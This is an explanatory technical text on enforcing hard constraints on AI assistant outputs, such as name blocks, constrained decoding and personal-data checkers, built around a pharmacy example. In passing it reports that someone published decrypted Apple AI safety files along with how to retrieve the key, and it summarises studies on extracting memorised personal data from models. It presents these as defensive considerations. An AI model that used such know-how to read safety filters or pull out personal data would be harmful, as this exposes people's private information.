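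In about April 2025 the political cartoonist Ted Rall reported in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies* that his name now produced the error too. He had written in 2023 that ChatGPT had libelled him. When he asked who had won a prize that he had won, or who had written a book that he had written, the chatbot either refused to answer or gave a wrong answer. The block removed his name but did not make the answers about him accurate. In the same month MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, still got the error for Turley. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since lifted the remaining blocks.

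### Name blocks and data protection law

Rall's experience bears on whether blocking a name can satisfy Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has filed two complaints that test this.

According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the first complaint concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI told him that it could not correct the date. It could block data on prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. A name filter is therefore a poor substitute for a correction, because removing one false date also removes every true statement about the person.

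The second complaint, noyb (2025), concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been a public figure. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons. The story was invented, but his home town and the number of his sons were correct. noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him. It also asked for a temporary restriction on processing his data and suggested a fine. noyb acknowledges in the complaint that a newer version of ChatGPT, which searches the web, may be less likely to repeat the story.

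Regulators have moved slowly. Italy's authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT's data processing in March 2023, and European regulators set up a joint task force a few weeks later. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025) reports that Poland's authority had been investigating a complaint about ChatGPT since September 2023 and had not decided it by March 2025. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken the lead in Holmen's case by June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending 20 months after filing. Developers therefore can't yet rely on a ruling that a name block satisfies the accuracy requirement.

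A list of blocked people is also sensitive, since it may reveal who has complained. Encryption doesn't necessarily keep such lists private. In 2025 the programmer BlueFalconHD published *Decrypted Generative Model Safety Files for Apple Intelligence*, which contains safety files for Apple's AI features and explains how to retrieve the decryption key. A developer who stores a block list on customers' devices should assume that somebody will read it.

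### Blocking a word while the model writes

ChatGPT's filter let the model produce the name and then removed the reply. Constrained decoding acts earlier, when the software picks the next token. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = e<sup>*s*<sub>*i*</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*s*<sub>*j*</sub></sup>,

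where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score of token *i* and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the software sets a token's score to minus infinity, the top of the fraction becomes zero and so does the token's probability. The other probabilities grow in proportion.

In the first section's example, the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", with 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Blocking "all" leaves a total of 0.56, and dividing each remaining probability by that total gives about 0.59 for "the", 0.27 for "your" and 0.14 for "that". Unlike a ban in the prompt, the block holds however probable the context makes the token.

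Blocking tokens works cleanly for a forbidden word that is always a single token, but few names are. Suppose a model splits "Marlow Health" into " Mar", "low" and " Health". Blocking " Health" everywhere would also prevent "Health checks", and blocking " Mar" could make it hard to write "Marlow Road". The block might not work anyway, because the model could build the name from other tokens, such as " M" and "arlow".

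The software could instead block " Health" only when the text so far ends in "Marlow". This allows harmless uses of the word but acts too late, because the model has already written "Marlow". After "It may be in stock at Marlow", the model might continue with "Pharmacy", and the customer would then read about a company that doesn't exist.

Backtracking avoids this by undoing the text that led to the violation. The software lets the model write freely and runs a matcher after each complete word. When the model finishes "It may be in stock at Marlow Health", the matcher finds the name and the software deletes all of it, including its first token, " Mar". The software then blocks " Mar" at that position and lets the model continue from "It may be in stock at", which it might now complete with "another pharmacy". If the model starts the name again with a different token, the software deletes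 the name and blocks that token too. These blocks apply only at that position, so the model can still write "Marlow Road" in the next sentence.

Each deletion wastes the tokens spent on the deleted words, so the developer needs to limit the number of attempts. The software also has to hold back a few words until the matcher has checked them, or the customer will see text vanish, as ChatGPT users did. The pharmacy sends only complete messages, so it would not have this delay. Both backtracking and token blocking require control over how the software picks tokens, which developers who use a hosted model often don't have. Token blocking can also guarantee valid JSON, which a later section covers.

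### How the methods compare in a game of Taboo

Candussio and colleagues compared these methods on the 194 Taboo cards described earlier, with the same two models, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS-20B. The target word is the word the model has to describe.

Their fixed block bans tokens before the model starts writing. For each forbidden word, software finds the stem and dictionary form, then blocks every token that begins with either form or is a prefix of one. This also blocks many harmless words. One card forbids the Italian exclamation "per la miseria", and the software treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as separate forbidden words. For that card, it blocked 2,171 tokens, including " permitting" and "larghezza" ("width"). It blocked an average of 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of 262,145.

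Their backtracking method checks each word only after the model has finished it, comparing the word's stem with the forbidden ones. If they match, the method returns to the word's first token and blocks that token at that position. On the "per la miseria" card, the model could still use "per" and "la".

They also tried steering Gemma's internal values. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal values down into features that people can often interpret, to find the feature that responded most strongly to each forbidden word. At every step, they pushed the values in one of the model's later layers away from those features. The prompt for this method did not mention the forbidden words.

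The next table gives the share of descriptions that complied. The figures in brackets are the share that contained the target word, which also counts as a failure because it gives away the answer.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% (1.5%) | 24.7% (12.9%) | 34.0% (4.1%) |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% (1.5%) | 72.2% (3.1%) | 97.4% (2.1%) |
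| Fixed token block | 98.5% (1.5%) | 82.5% (17.5%) | 92.3% (7.7%) |
| Backtracking | 96.4% (3.6%) | 82.0% (17.5%) | 87.1% (12.4%) |
| Steering | 55.7% (1.0%) | not tested | not tested |

For Gemma, both decoding methods did better than the prompt and eliminated the forbidden words. All the remaining failures were descriptions that used the target word. Steering did far worse than a plain instruction, leaving a forbidden word in 31.4% of the descriptions, so it can't enforce a hard constraint.

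With reasoning on, GPT-OSS-20B complied more often when the prompt stated the ban than under either decoding method. The difference comes almost entirely from use of the target word. The prompt never told the models to avoid it, and the software blocked only the words listed on the card and their relatives. If a card asked for a description of "pharmacy" and the software blocked "medicine" and "chemist", "pharmacy" itself might well become the most likely word left. With the fixed block, the model used no forbidden words in this condition, so the block enforced the ban on listed words better than the prompt did.

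The researchers could have blocked the target word as well, but the leaks show a general weakness of blocking. Blocking the model's most likely word makes it output another, which the developer may dislike just as much. If the pharmacy's software blocks "Marlow Health", the model may recommend another competitor. The developer should therefore read a sample of the replies that the block changed.

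With reasoning on, backtracking also let a forbidden word through in 1.0% of GPT-OSS-20B's descriptions, and only a related form in another 0.5%. That is about three of 194 descriptions, so the finished text still needs to be searched for them. When the same model used reasoning and only a prompt, the paper's detailed results also list a verbatim forbidden word in 1.0% of descriptions, although its text mentions only related forms for that condition.

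People also broke the rules. When eight annotators described words, 97.5% of their carefully written descriptions complied, but only 82.1% of their spontaneous ones did, mostly because they used related forms of the forbidden words.

### What blocking does to the rest of the text

A description that breaks no rule can still be useless to the other players. Candussio and colleagues measured this by giving each description to a model acting as guesser and recording whether the beginning of the target word was among the guesser's ten most likely next tokens. The results for Gemma's descriptions follow.

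| Method | Guesser: Gemma 3 4B | Guesser: GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Ban in the prompt | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Fixed token block | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Backtracking | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Steering | 21.1% | 5.7% |

The ban in the prompt cut the success rate by more than half with both guessers, while the two decoding methods kept more of the information. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes a model overly cautious, whereas blocking the obvious words leads it to produce a precise paraphrase. For Gemma, the fixed block leaked the target word no more often than the prompt did, so leaks don't explain its advantage. They may well explain part of its advantage for GPT-OSS-20B, since the answer is easy to guess from a description that contains it.

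The methods ranked similarly with human guessers, who found the target from 38.1% of the descriptions written under a decoding constraint, 31.0% of those written with steering and 23.4% of those written from a prompt. The percentages imply only about 60 guesses each for decoding and prompting, so the gap between those two could be due to chance. All the methods did much worse than human players, whose descriptions led other people to the right word 85% to 95% of the time.

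Blocking tokens can also make the model write odd text. About 6% of the descriptions written under decoding constraints slipped into another language, most often English, French or Spanish, compared with 45% of the steered descriptions and none of the prompted ones. When asked to describe semolina, Gemma under a decoding constraint wrote a fluent sentence that broke no rule but described a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear.

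A matcher would pass that sentence, and also a pharmacy reply that avoided the rival's name by giving a customer the wrong opening hours. If the pharmacy ran its own model, backtracking would be the better of the two decoding methods for its ban, because it still allows "Marlow Road" and "health checks". The developer would have to test the content of the replies as well as check that the name is absent.

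## Personal data: finding it in an output

In August 2026, a customer of an online pharmacy sent an angry WhatsApp message asking for her money back to Fernando, a Spanish engineer with no connection to the pharmacy. Google's Gemini Flash had given her his number as the pharmacy's. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that Fernando received at least eight misdirected messages or calls between August and October, including some from people looking for a laser treatment, a used mountain bike or a car wash. Another person who contacted him, a cook looking for restaurant work, had got his number from ChatGPT. Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke* describes an earlier complaint from a Reddit user, who for about a month got calls from strangers looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith.

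The personal-data rule is the hardest of the pharmacy's three to check because whether a reply breaks it often depends on facts that are not in the reply. A checker reading Gemini's reply would have found an ordinary phone number in a sentence about a pharmacy. The number may have come from the model's training data or a web page it had just read, or the model may have made up a number that happened to be Fernando's. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reported in late November that experts were investigating the source.

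### What the law counts as personal data

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone can identify them directly or indirectly, for example from a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier, or details of their physical, genetic, economic or social identity. The definition covers published information, such as the pharmacist's direct line, and information about people who are identifiable without being named, such as the head teacher from the second section.

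American health privacy rules, issued under a 1996 law called HIPAA, offer a list instead. Health information no longer counts as identifiable once an organisation has removed 18 kinds of identifier and does not know of any way to identify the person from the rest. The list covers:

- names, places smaller than a state, and dates tied to the person, except the year
- phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
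- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers, web addresses and IP addresses
- fingerprints and other biometric data, and full-face photographs
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

A program can search for most of these, but the last item and the condition about the remaining information require judgement. The pharmacy's rule is a different list. It includes medicines, which are not on the American list because they are the information that list is meant to protect. The pharmacy's list leaves out most dates, so "Your prescription of 3 March is ready" would pass its check, although the American list includes that date.

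### Memorised, guessed or copied

Models can repeat personal data from the web pages they trained on. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from that data and gave each model up to 80 of the tokens before each item. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly. It repeated about 20% of the email addresses but fewer than 5% of the phone numbers. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7% of the items.

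A correct answer does not prove that the model memorised it. After somebody's name, an address of the form firstname.lastname@gmail.com is an easy guess. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, therefore measured how much of each item the prompt already contained:

cue = (longest run of characters that the item shares with the prompt) / (length of the item).

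Suppose a web page lists the fax number 01632 960148 just before the phone number 01632 960147. The first 10 of their 11 digits match, so the cue is 10/11, or about 0.91.

The study, from January 2026, covered 32 languages and three open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average cue was 0.90 for the email addresses it reproduced and 0.50 for the rest. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. The model reproduced almost none of the items with a cue below 0.5.

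Luo and colleagues also tested the model on 16,826 items that were not in the training data. At each cue level, the model reconstructed these about as often as items it had trained on, so the cues explain most of the correct reconstructions. Eight statistical tests of whether the model had seen a given address did little better than chance. Subramani and colleagues did not control for cues, and some of their 13.6% may be good guesses too.

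Whether the model remembered a phone number or guessed it matters little for a hard constraint, because the number's owner can be called either way. When Luo and colleagues asked the largest model for lists of email addresses and phone numbers without naming anyone, the rate of real ones was below 0.3%, but that still came to 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers.

The study does not cover data that a developer adds by fine-tuning. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuned models predict personal data from their training examples with more confidence. But for models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of items the researchers could extract. A pharmacy that fine-tunes a model on old customer conversations should remove the personal data first.

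The pharmacy's assistant is more likely to copy data from its input, which contains the customer's record from the order database, including the name, home address and medicines.

### Known values, patterns and checksums

The easiest check uses data the pharmacy already has. The software that put the customer's record into the model's input can search the reply for each value in that record. It should ignore spaces and punctuation and convert phone numbers to one form, so that "+44 1632 960147" matches "01632 960147". This catches copied data reliably, but it misses anything the model reproduces from its training data or generates without a source.

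A pattern can find values that the software doesn't know in advance. The pharmacy's order numbers match `PH-[0-9]{6}`, and an email address is a string of permitted characters with an @ sign and a domain. Some numbers also contain a check digit, which a program can use to reject strings that only look right. Payment cards use the Luhn test:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit exceeds 9, subtract 9.
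3. Add up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

The card number 4012 8888 8888 1881, which payment companies publish for testing, works out as follows.

| Digit | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

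The total is 90, so the number passes. Changing any single digit makes it fail. If the last digit were 2, for example, the total would be 91. One in ten random 16-digit numbers passes, so the test removes about 90% of the false alarms from such numbers. The test can't show whether a bank has issued the card or who owns it. A card number with a typing error fails, though a reader might still work out the right one.

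Phone numbers have no check digit, and patterns for them are much less precise. Subramani and colleagues improved an existing set of patterns and added rules, such as requiring that the area code exist and that no ISBN (book number) appear nearby. They ran the patterns on the Pile, Pythia's training dataset, and checked a sample of the matches by hand to estimate how many were real.

| Type | Matches | Estimated real | Share real |
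|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 57% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 22% |
| The same with the prefix +1 | 172,326 | 28,987 | 17% |

One false match was 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store. Its first three digits, 214, are an area code for Dallas. The older patterns did even worse, with precision close to zero for phone numbers. The researchers checked only matches, so the study doesn't show how many real numbers the patterns missed.

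The pharmacy can avoid most of these false alarms with a list of permitted values. Its assistant has no reason to send any phone number except those of the branches, so the software can block any reply containing something that resembles a phone number but isn't on the list, much as it checks order numbers against the customer's record. It doesn't have to work out whether a number is private, memorised or invented. Such a check would have kept Fernando's number out of a pharmacy's own messages. It couldn't have helped with Gemini, which answers questions about every business and has no short list of permitted numbers.

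Pattern matching works less well for names and addresses. No pattern can distinguish the name "Grace" from the ordinary word, or a home address such as "14 Marlow Road" from the address of a branch. A list of customers' names would also match many harmless words.

### How Privacy Filter labels text

A span model marks the stretches of a text, or spans, that contain a certain kind of information. In April, OpenAI (2026) released one called Privacy Filter, which anyone may download, modify and use commercially. It has 1.5 billion parameters and uses 50 million of them per token. It can run on a laptop, so, as OpenAI points out, unfiltered data can stay on the developer's machine.

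Privacy Filter started as a model that predicts the next token. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) replaced its output layer and trained it to label tokens instead (*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*). It labels the whole text in one pass and can use the words on both sides of each token. In "442 222 47571 is my home landline number", the words after the digits can help it recognise the phone number.

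The model scores each of 33 labels for every token. One label means the token isn't personal data. The other 32 each combine one of eight categories with one of four positions: the beginning, inside or end of a span, or a single-token span. The sentence "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." gets these labels if each word is one token.

| Ben | Morgan | lives | at | 12 | 3rd | St. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
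| person, beginning | person, end | none | none | address, beginning | address, inside | address, end |

Choosing the best label for each token separately can give impossible results, such as a name that begins but never ends. Privacy Filter instead uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the sequence of labels with the highest total score among those that are allowed. Suppose the model gives these invented probabilities:

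- "Ben": beginning of a name 0.60, single-word name 0.35, none 0.05
- "Morgan": none 0.50, end of a name 0.45.

The highest-scoring labels, chosen separately, are "beginning" and "none", but that sequence is not allowed. Among the allowed sequences, "beginning, end" scores 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27 and "single, none" scores 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.175. The algorithm picks "beginning, end", so the filter marks the full name.

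Developers can adjust how readily the algorithm starts, extends and closes spans without retraining the model. Halving the weight for extending a span would lower the first score to 0.135, so the second sequence would win and the filter would mark only "Ben". Settings that favour starting and extending spans raise recall but cause more false alarms. Each setting is called an operating point.

The eight categories cover most of the pharmacy's rule, but not all of it.

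| Category | What it covers | Item in the pharmacy's rule |
|---|---|---|
| `private_person` | Names and usernames of private individuals | Name |
| `private_address` | Addresses linked to a private individual | Home address |
| `private_email` | Personal email addresses | Email address |
| `private_phone` | Phone numbers of private individuals | Phone number |
| `private_date` | Dates of birth and other identifying dates | Date of birth |
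| `account_number` | Card, bank and other account numbers | Possibly the order number |
| `private_url` | Private web addresses and IP addresses | None |
| `secret` | Passwords and other credentials | None |

The filter has no category for medicines, but the pharmacy could search replies for the drug names in its own stock list. The filter also can't determine whose order number a reply contains. Any change to the definitions, such as adding a category or an exception, requires fine-tuning because developers can't make it through a setting.

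### What Privacy Filter catches and misses

De Bourcy and colleagues tested the filter on several datasets, including PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic collection in six languages, and SPY, a set of synthetic medical and legal questions. They counted each token as right or wrong.

| Dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| SPY, before fine-tuning | 41.4% | 79.5% |
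| SPY, after fine-tuning on 1% of its training data | 88.8% | 87.1% |
| SPY, after fine-tuning on 10% of its training data | 96.3% | 96.0% |

Much of the gap between the two datasets comes from a different definition of personal data. SPY labels only information about the person asking the question, so marking a relative or doctor counts as a false alarm. SPY also contains unusual kinds of account number, which the filter often misses. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the training data was enough for the filter to learn SPY's definitions. The pharmacy could likewise fine-tune the filter on examples that mark home addresses but not the addresses of its branches.

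Scoring by token also gives credit for finding part of an item, even if the rest still identifies the person. On PII-Masking-300k, the F1 score is 0.960 for tokens but 0.926 for complete spans. F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall.

The filter depends heavily on context. De Bourcy and colleagues built about 1,200 short English examples in each of three forms: a value alone, a value after a clue such as "This is my home landline number", and a value before the clue. The table gives recall for five of the eight categories and for all eight together.

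| Category | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 96.2% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Names | 88.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| Phone numbers | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| Dates | 22.0% | 89.4% | 49.6% |
| Addresses | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| All eight categories | 58.4% | 86.3% | 70.5% |

These results matter for the pharmacy because a text message contains little context. The filter recognises street addresses poorly even with a clue, so it could easily miss the home address in "We will deliver to 14 Marlow Road". It does best on email addresses, which a simple pattern can also find.

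The filter can miss personal data when the clue that identifies it comes much earlier in the conversation. In one test, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later, as the value of "marigold". The filter missed the number more often when the two messages were further apart. It also caught only 67.4% of the personal data when digits were written as words ("two six eight") and 63.1% when odd spacing broke up the text.

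With a clue before the value, recall was 95.6% in English but between 71.5% (Turkish) and 83% in the eleven other languages tested. The model card gives both 86.3% and 95.6%, in different tables, for what appears to be the same set of 1,181 English examples, with no explanation for the difference. The comparison between languages is therefore more useful than the exact percentages. On a second set of synthetic texts, recall ranged from 80.1% for Hausa to 93.1% for Portuguese.

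According to the model card, the filter may also miss uncommon names, names that follow regional customs, and initials. The card describes the filter as an aid to removing personal data, with no guarantee of anonymity or legal compliance, and advises keeping human review for medical and other sensitive work. The filter even raises a false alarm in OpenAI's announcement, where it masks the scheduled date of a product launch in a sample email, 18 September 2026, as private although the date identifies nobody.

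### Independent tests

The filter was less accurate in outside tests, but the type of error varied between them. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the filter without fine-tuning on 32 datasets and counted a span as correct only if it matched exactly. On English customer support messages, the closest match to the pharmacy's, recall was 84.1% and precision was 46.2%. Recall was also much higher than precision on medical questions, at 81.8% and 32.4%.

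*Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (Steele, 2026) reports the opposite. On more than 500 real documents, precision was between 77% and 85%, but recall was only 38% on health records and 10% on web pages. Steele works for Tonic.ai, which sells a competing product, and the test used Tonic's own definitions of personal data. Some of the misses he shows are a company's address and its email address for orders, which Privacy Filter is meant to leave alone. The pharmacy also wants its branches' details to pass. But the filter also missed the card digits in "a Visa ending in 4427", and the different definitions probably can't explain a recall as low as 10%.

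Changing the operating point helped less than Steele had hoped. With aggressive settings, the filter found 14 of the 15 items in his four illustrative examples, but it marked five times as much text as before, including words such as "our" and "please". Fine-tuning worked better. After the filter was trained on 500 labelled documents from four fields, its F1 score on health records was 0.92. Training on 100 documents made hardly any difference.

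Uppala's results by category confirm that names and addresses are detected least accurately. Average F1 was 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but 0.49 for addresses and 0.40 for names. On general texts, F1 for names was 0.40 in English but 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Many names in such texts probably belong to public figures, whom the filter is designed to ignore. That could partly explain the low scores, but not the gap between languages.

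Privacy Filter still did better than Presidio, a widely used free tool from Microsoft that combines patterns with an older kind of language model. On the customer support messages, Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.60 and Presidio's was 0.43. Uppala also fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, which overtook Privacy Filter after about 500 labelled examples in English and 100 in French, German or Spanish. The comparison favours XLM-RoBERTa, because it got credit for spans that only overlapped the right answer. Uppala tells engineers to expect "false-positive rates" of 40% to 55%, but these appear to be the share of alarms that are false. The study doesn't report the share of clean replies that the filter would flag.

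### Model judges

A model judge costs the most because each check needs another call to a large model, but unlike a span model with fixed categories, it can apply a rule written in ordinary language. The pharmacy could tell it to allow the current customer's order number, or ask it whether local people would recognise the head teacher.

Uppala gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a related task, asking it to list every piece of personal data in a text. On medical questions, it found 94.9% of the items, compared with 81.8% for Privacy Filter, and had a higher F1 (0.70 against 0.46). On customer support messages, its F1 was lower than Privacy Filter's (0.42 against 0.60), partly because it often got an item's exact boundaries wrong. These errors matter for masking, but not for a checker that only has to pass or block a reply.

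A judge also creates a place where personal data can leak. It receives the unchecked reply and may run on another company's servers, and its explanation of a decision may repeat the data. The pharmacy can ask for only a yes or no and discard any other answer.

### Personal data in written reasoning

*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, March 2026) gives the most direct comparison of the different kinds of checker, using models that write out their reasoning. The researchers put synthetic personal data of 11 types into prompts for six models, including Claude Opus, OpenAI's o3 and Llama 3.3, then asked for the data either directly or with a request to reason step by step. They ran each combination of model, data type and question style 100 times and counted a leak if the value appeared anywhere in the reasoning or the answer.

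Step-by-step reasoning raised the average leak rate from 52.3% to 86.3%. Llama 3.3 repeated an email address in 1% of direct answers but in every answer with reasoning. The rate for o3, which leaked least, rose from 16.8% to 63.7%. Most models leaked more as soon as the researchers allowed any reasoning, and a larger reasoning budget made little difference. The rate for o3 kept rising, from zero with 138 tokens to 56.7% with 1,035, perhaps because short budgets cut off its answers.

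In the test, the user supplied the data as their own and then asked for it back, so these rates don't predict how often an assistant would reveal data to a stranger. The study shows that a model may keep a value out of a direct answer and still write it in its reasoning. The pharmacy's customers never see the reasoning, but employees may if the software stores it in a log, so the developer should check or delete those logs.

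The researchers then tested the following checkers on the outputs with reasoning. In the risk-weighted F1, a card or Social Security number has nine times the weight of a name, and a phone number or email address has three times the weight of a name.

| Checker | Recall | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 41.4% | 0.63 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 32.1% | 0.31 |
| Span model (GLiNER2) | 56.0% | 0.84 |
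| Judge: o4-mini | 49.2% | 0.68 |
| Judge: Claude Opus | 84.8% | 0.74 |

The patterns covered only seven of the 11 types and could not find names, employers, job titles or a person's sex. They did better on the weighted score because card numbers and Social Security numbers have a fixed form. GLiNER2, a small model with 205 million parameters, missed many names and jobs but caught most of the high-risk numbers. Claude Opus caught the most overall but missed some of the high-risk numbers.

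The best checker also depended on which model wrote the text. Claude Opus caught at least 99% of the leaks from Llama 3.3 and Mixtral but only 52% of those from DeepSeek-R1, for which the patterns had the best weighted score. Ahrend and colleagues conclude that a judge has to be a capable model, since o4-mini did much worse than Opus. But Opus also had a longer prompt, with a list of risk categories and two worked examples, which may explain part of the difference.

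Ahrend and colleagues found the leaks by searching each output for the value they had put into the prompt, ignoring capitals and spaces. They also looked for partial leaks, but every leak contained the whole value. A developer whose software supplies the data can run the same search, which would catch every direct copy that these checkers missed. The pharmacy should therefore search for known values first and use the other checkers for data it doesn't already have.

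### What the error rates mean in use

A recall of 98% sounds high, but one reply can contain several pieces of personal data. Suppose a reply gives a name, an address, a phone number, a date of birth and an email address, and a checker catches each with a probability of 98%. If its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all five is

0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.904.

In almost one in ten such replies, masking only the items that the checker found would leave at least one piece of personal data visible. Blocking the whole reply is safer for the pharmacy here, because the checker has to flag only one item.

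As the first section showed, most alarms can be false when violations are rare. Suppose the pharmacy sends a million replies and 0.1% of them contain personal data. A checker with a recall of 98% and a false alarm rate of 1% would give these results.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Compliant reply | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,970 | 989,030 | 1,000,000 |

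Only 980 of the 10,970 alarms are real, or about 9%, and 20 violations still reach customers. Privacy Filter's benchmark precision of 94.0% doesn't predict this low share, because it was measured on texts full of personal data, and almost all of the pharmacy's replies contain none. For short messages, 20 misses may also be an underestimate. If the checker caught only 58.4% of violations, which is Privacy Filter's recall for values without a clue, it would miss 416 of the 1,000.

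A second, more expensive checker could review only the alarms. If a model judge rejects 95% of the false alarms and confirms 98% of the real ones, about 960 real alarms and 500 false ones remain, so precision rises to about 66%. The pharmacy pays for 10,970 judge calls instead of a million. But the judge releases about 20 real violations, which doubles the number that reach customers to 40. For a hard constraint, the pharmacy should block all 10,970 replies and use the judge only to choose which alarms a person reads first.

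## What to do when a check finds a violation

The pharmacy's specification blocks every reply that fails a check and sends a fixed text instead. This is the safest option, but it deprives many customers of a good answer, because most alarms for personal data are false. A developer can also redact the offending words, have a model rewrite the reply, generate a new one, fill in a template, or pass the conversation to a person.

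### Six responses and how they go wrong

Withholding the reply and sending a fixed text instead works for every rule, but the refusal can reveal the information being withheld. Suppose a stranger asks the pharmacy, "Is order PH-204931 for Ann Lee?" The checker would pass "No" but block "Yes, that is Ann Lee's order", so a stranger who receives the fixed text can infer that the order is hers. The software can prevent this by answering every question about somebody else's order with the fixed text.

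A withheld reply may still be stored in a log. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a product with guardrails, vendors' usual term for checks on the text going into and out of a model. If the developer has switched on the product's detailed logs, they keep the full text of every blocked reply.

Redaction removes only the offending words. Databricks' product can replace personal data with labels such as [NAME] or [EMAIL], which works well when readers need the rest of the document. But the remaining text can still identify the person. "The insulin for [NAME], who runs the bakery next to our Marlow Road branch, is ready" could let neighbours work out who has diabetes. Redacting a forbidden name can also garble the text. Replacing a rival pharmacy's name with "another pharmacy", for example, turns "Prices are on marlowhealth.example" into "Prices are on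 another pharmacy.example".

A second call to a model can rewrite the whole sentence, so the result reads better. This suits length limits and forbidden names, because code can check the new version exactly. But a rewrite can satisfy every rule and still be false. A model asked to remove the rival's name from "Marlow Health opens on Sundays" might write "Our pharmacy opens on Sundays". Rewriting a sentence that contains personal data also sends that data to a model again.

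Generating a new reply from the original prompt is the easiest option to program. It helps when the violation happened by chance, but not when the question leads the model to break the rule.

A template contains only text that the developer has approved and a few values from the database, but it may not fit the question. "Please call your branch" is harmless when a customer wants to compare prices, but dangerous when a parent writes at night that a child has swallowed too many tablets. The pharmacy needs a separate text for emergencies that gives the emergency number. It must add that number to its list of permitted phone numbers, or the check will block the text.

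A person can decide cases that a program can't, such as whether local people would recognise the baker. But reading the 10,970 alarms in the previous section's example would take about 366 hours at two minutes each. Customers would wait much longer for a reply, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to approve replies without reading them properly.

### Why retries help less than expected

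If each attempt complies with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts complies is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.5, at least one of two attempts succeeds 75% of the time, and at least one of five succeeds 97%. The formula overestimates the chance of success when some questions are harder than others, as with the pharmacy's length rule. With a limit of 260 characters in the prompt, 150 of 10,000 replies were too long, and 50 of those were to customers who insisted on a full explanation.

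A second attempt would fix about 99 of the 100 ordinary long replies and none of the other 50, leaving about 51. Further attempts would never bring the number below 50. If every reply had the same 1.5% chance of being too long, a second attempt would leave only 10,000 × 0.015², or about 2, long replies.

Vasileva measured this effect with the earlier test of up to 12 simultaneous rules. In one experiment, the models had five attempts at each task and succeeded if any attempt satisfied every rule. In another, they received their own answers back and had to check and revise them. In a third, they were told to plan before writing. Each experiment used three models.

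| Method | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Five attempts | GPT-5.2 | Joint pass rate up by as much as 22 points (53 predicted) |
| Five attempts | Claude Opus 4.6 | Up by as much as 22 points (54 predicted) |
| Five attempts | Llama 4 Maverick | Up by as much as 24 points (51 predicted) |
| Self-correction | Claude Opus 4.7 | Joint pass rate unchanged |
| Self-correction | GPT-5.5 | Up by 3.7 points |
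| Self-correction | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Up by 11.5 points |
| Planning | Claude Opus 4.7 | Decay factor down by 0.017 |
| Planning | GPT-5.5 | Decay factor up by 0.021 |
| Planning | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Decay factor up by 0.014 |

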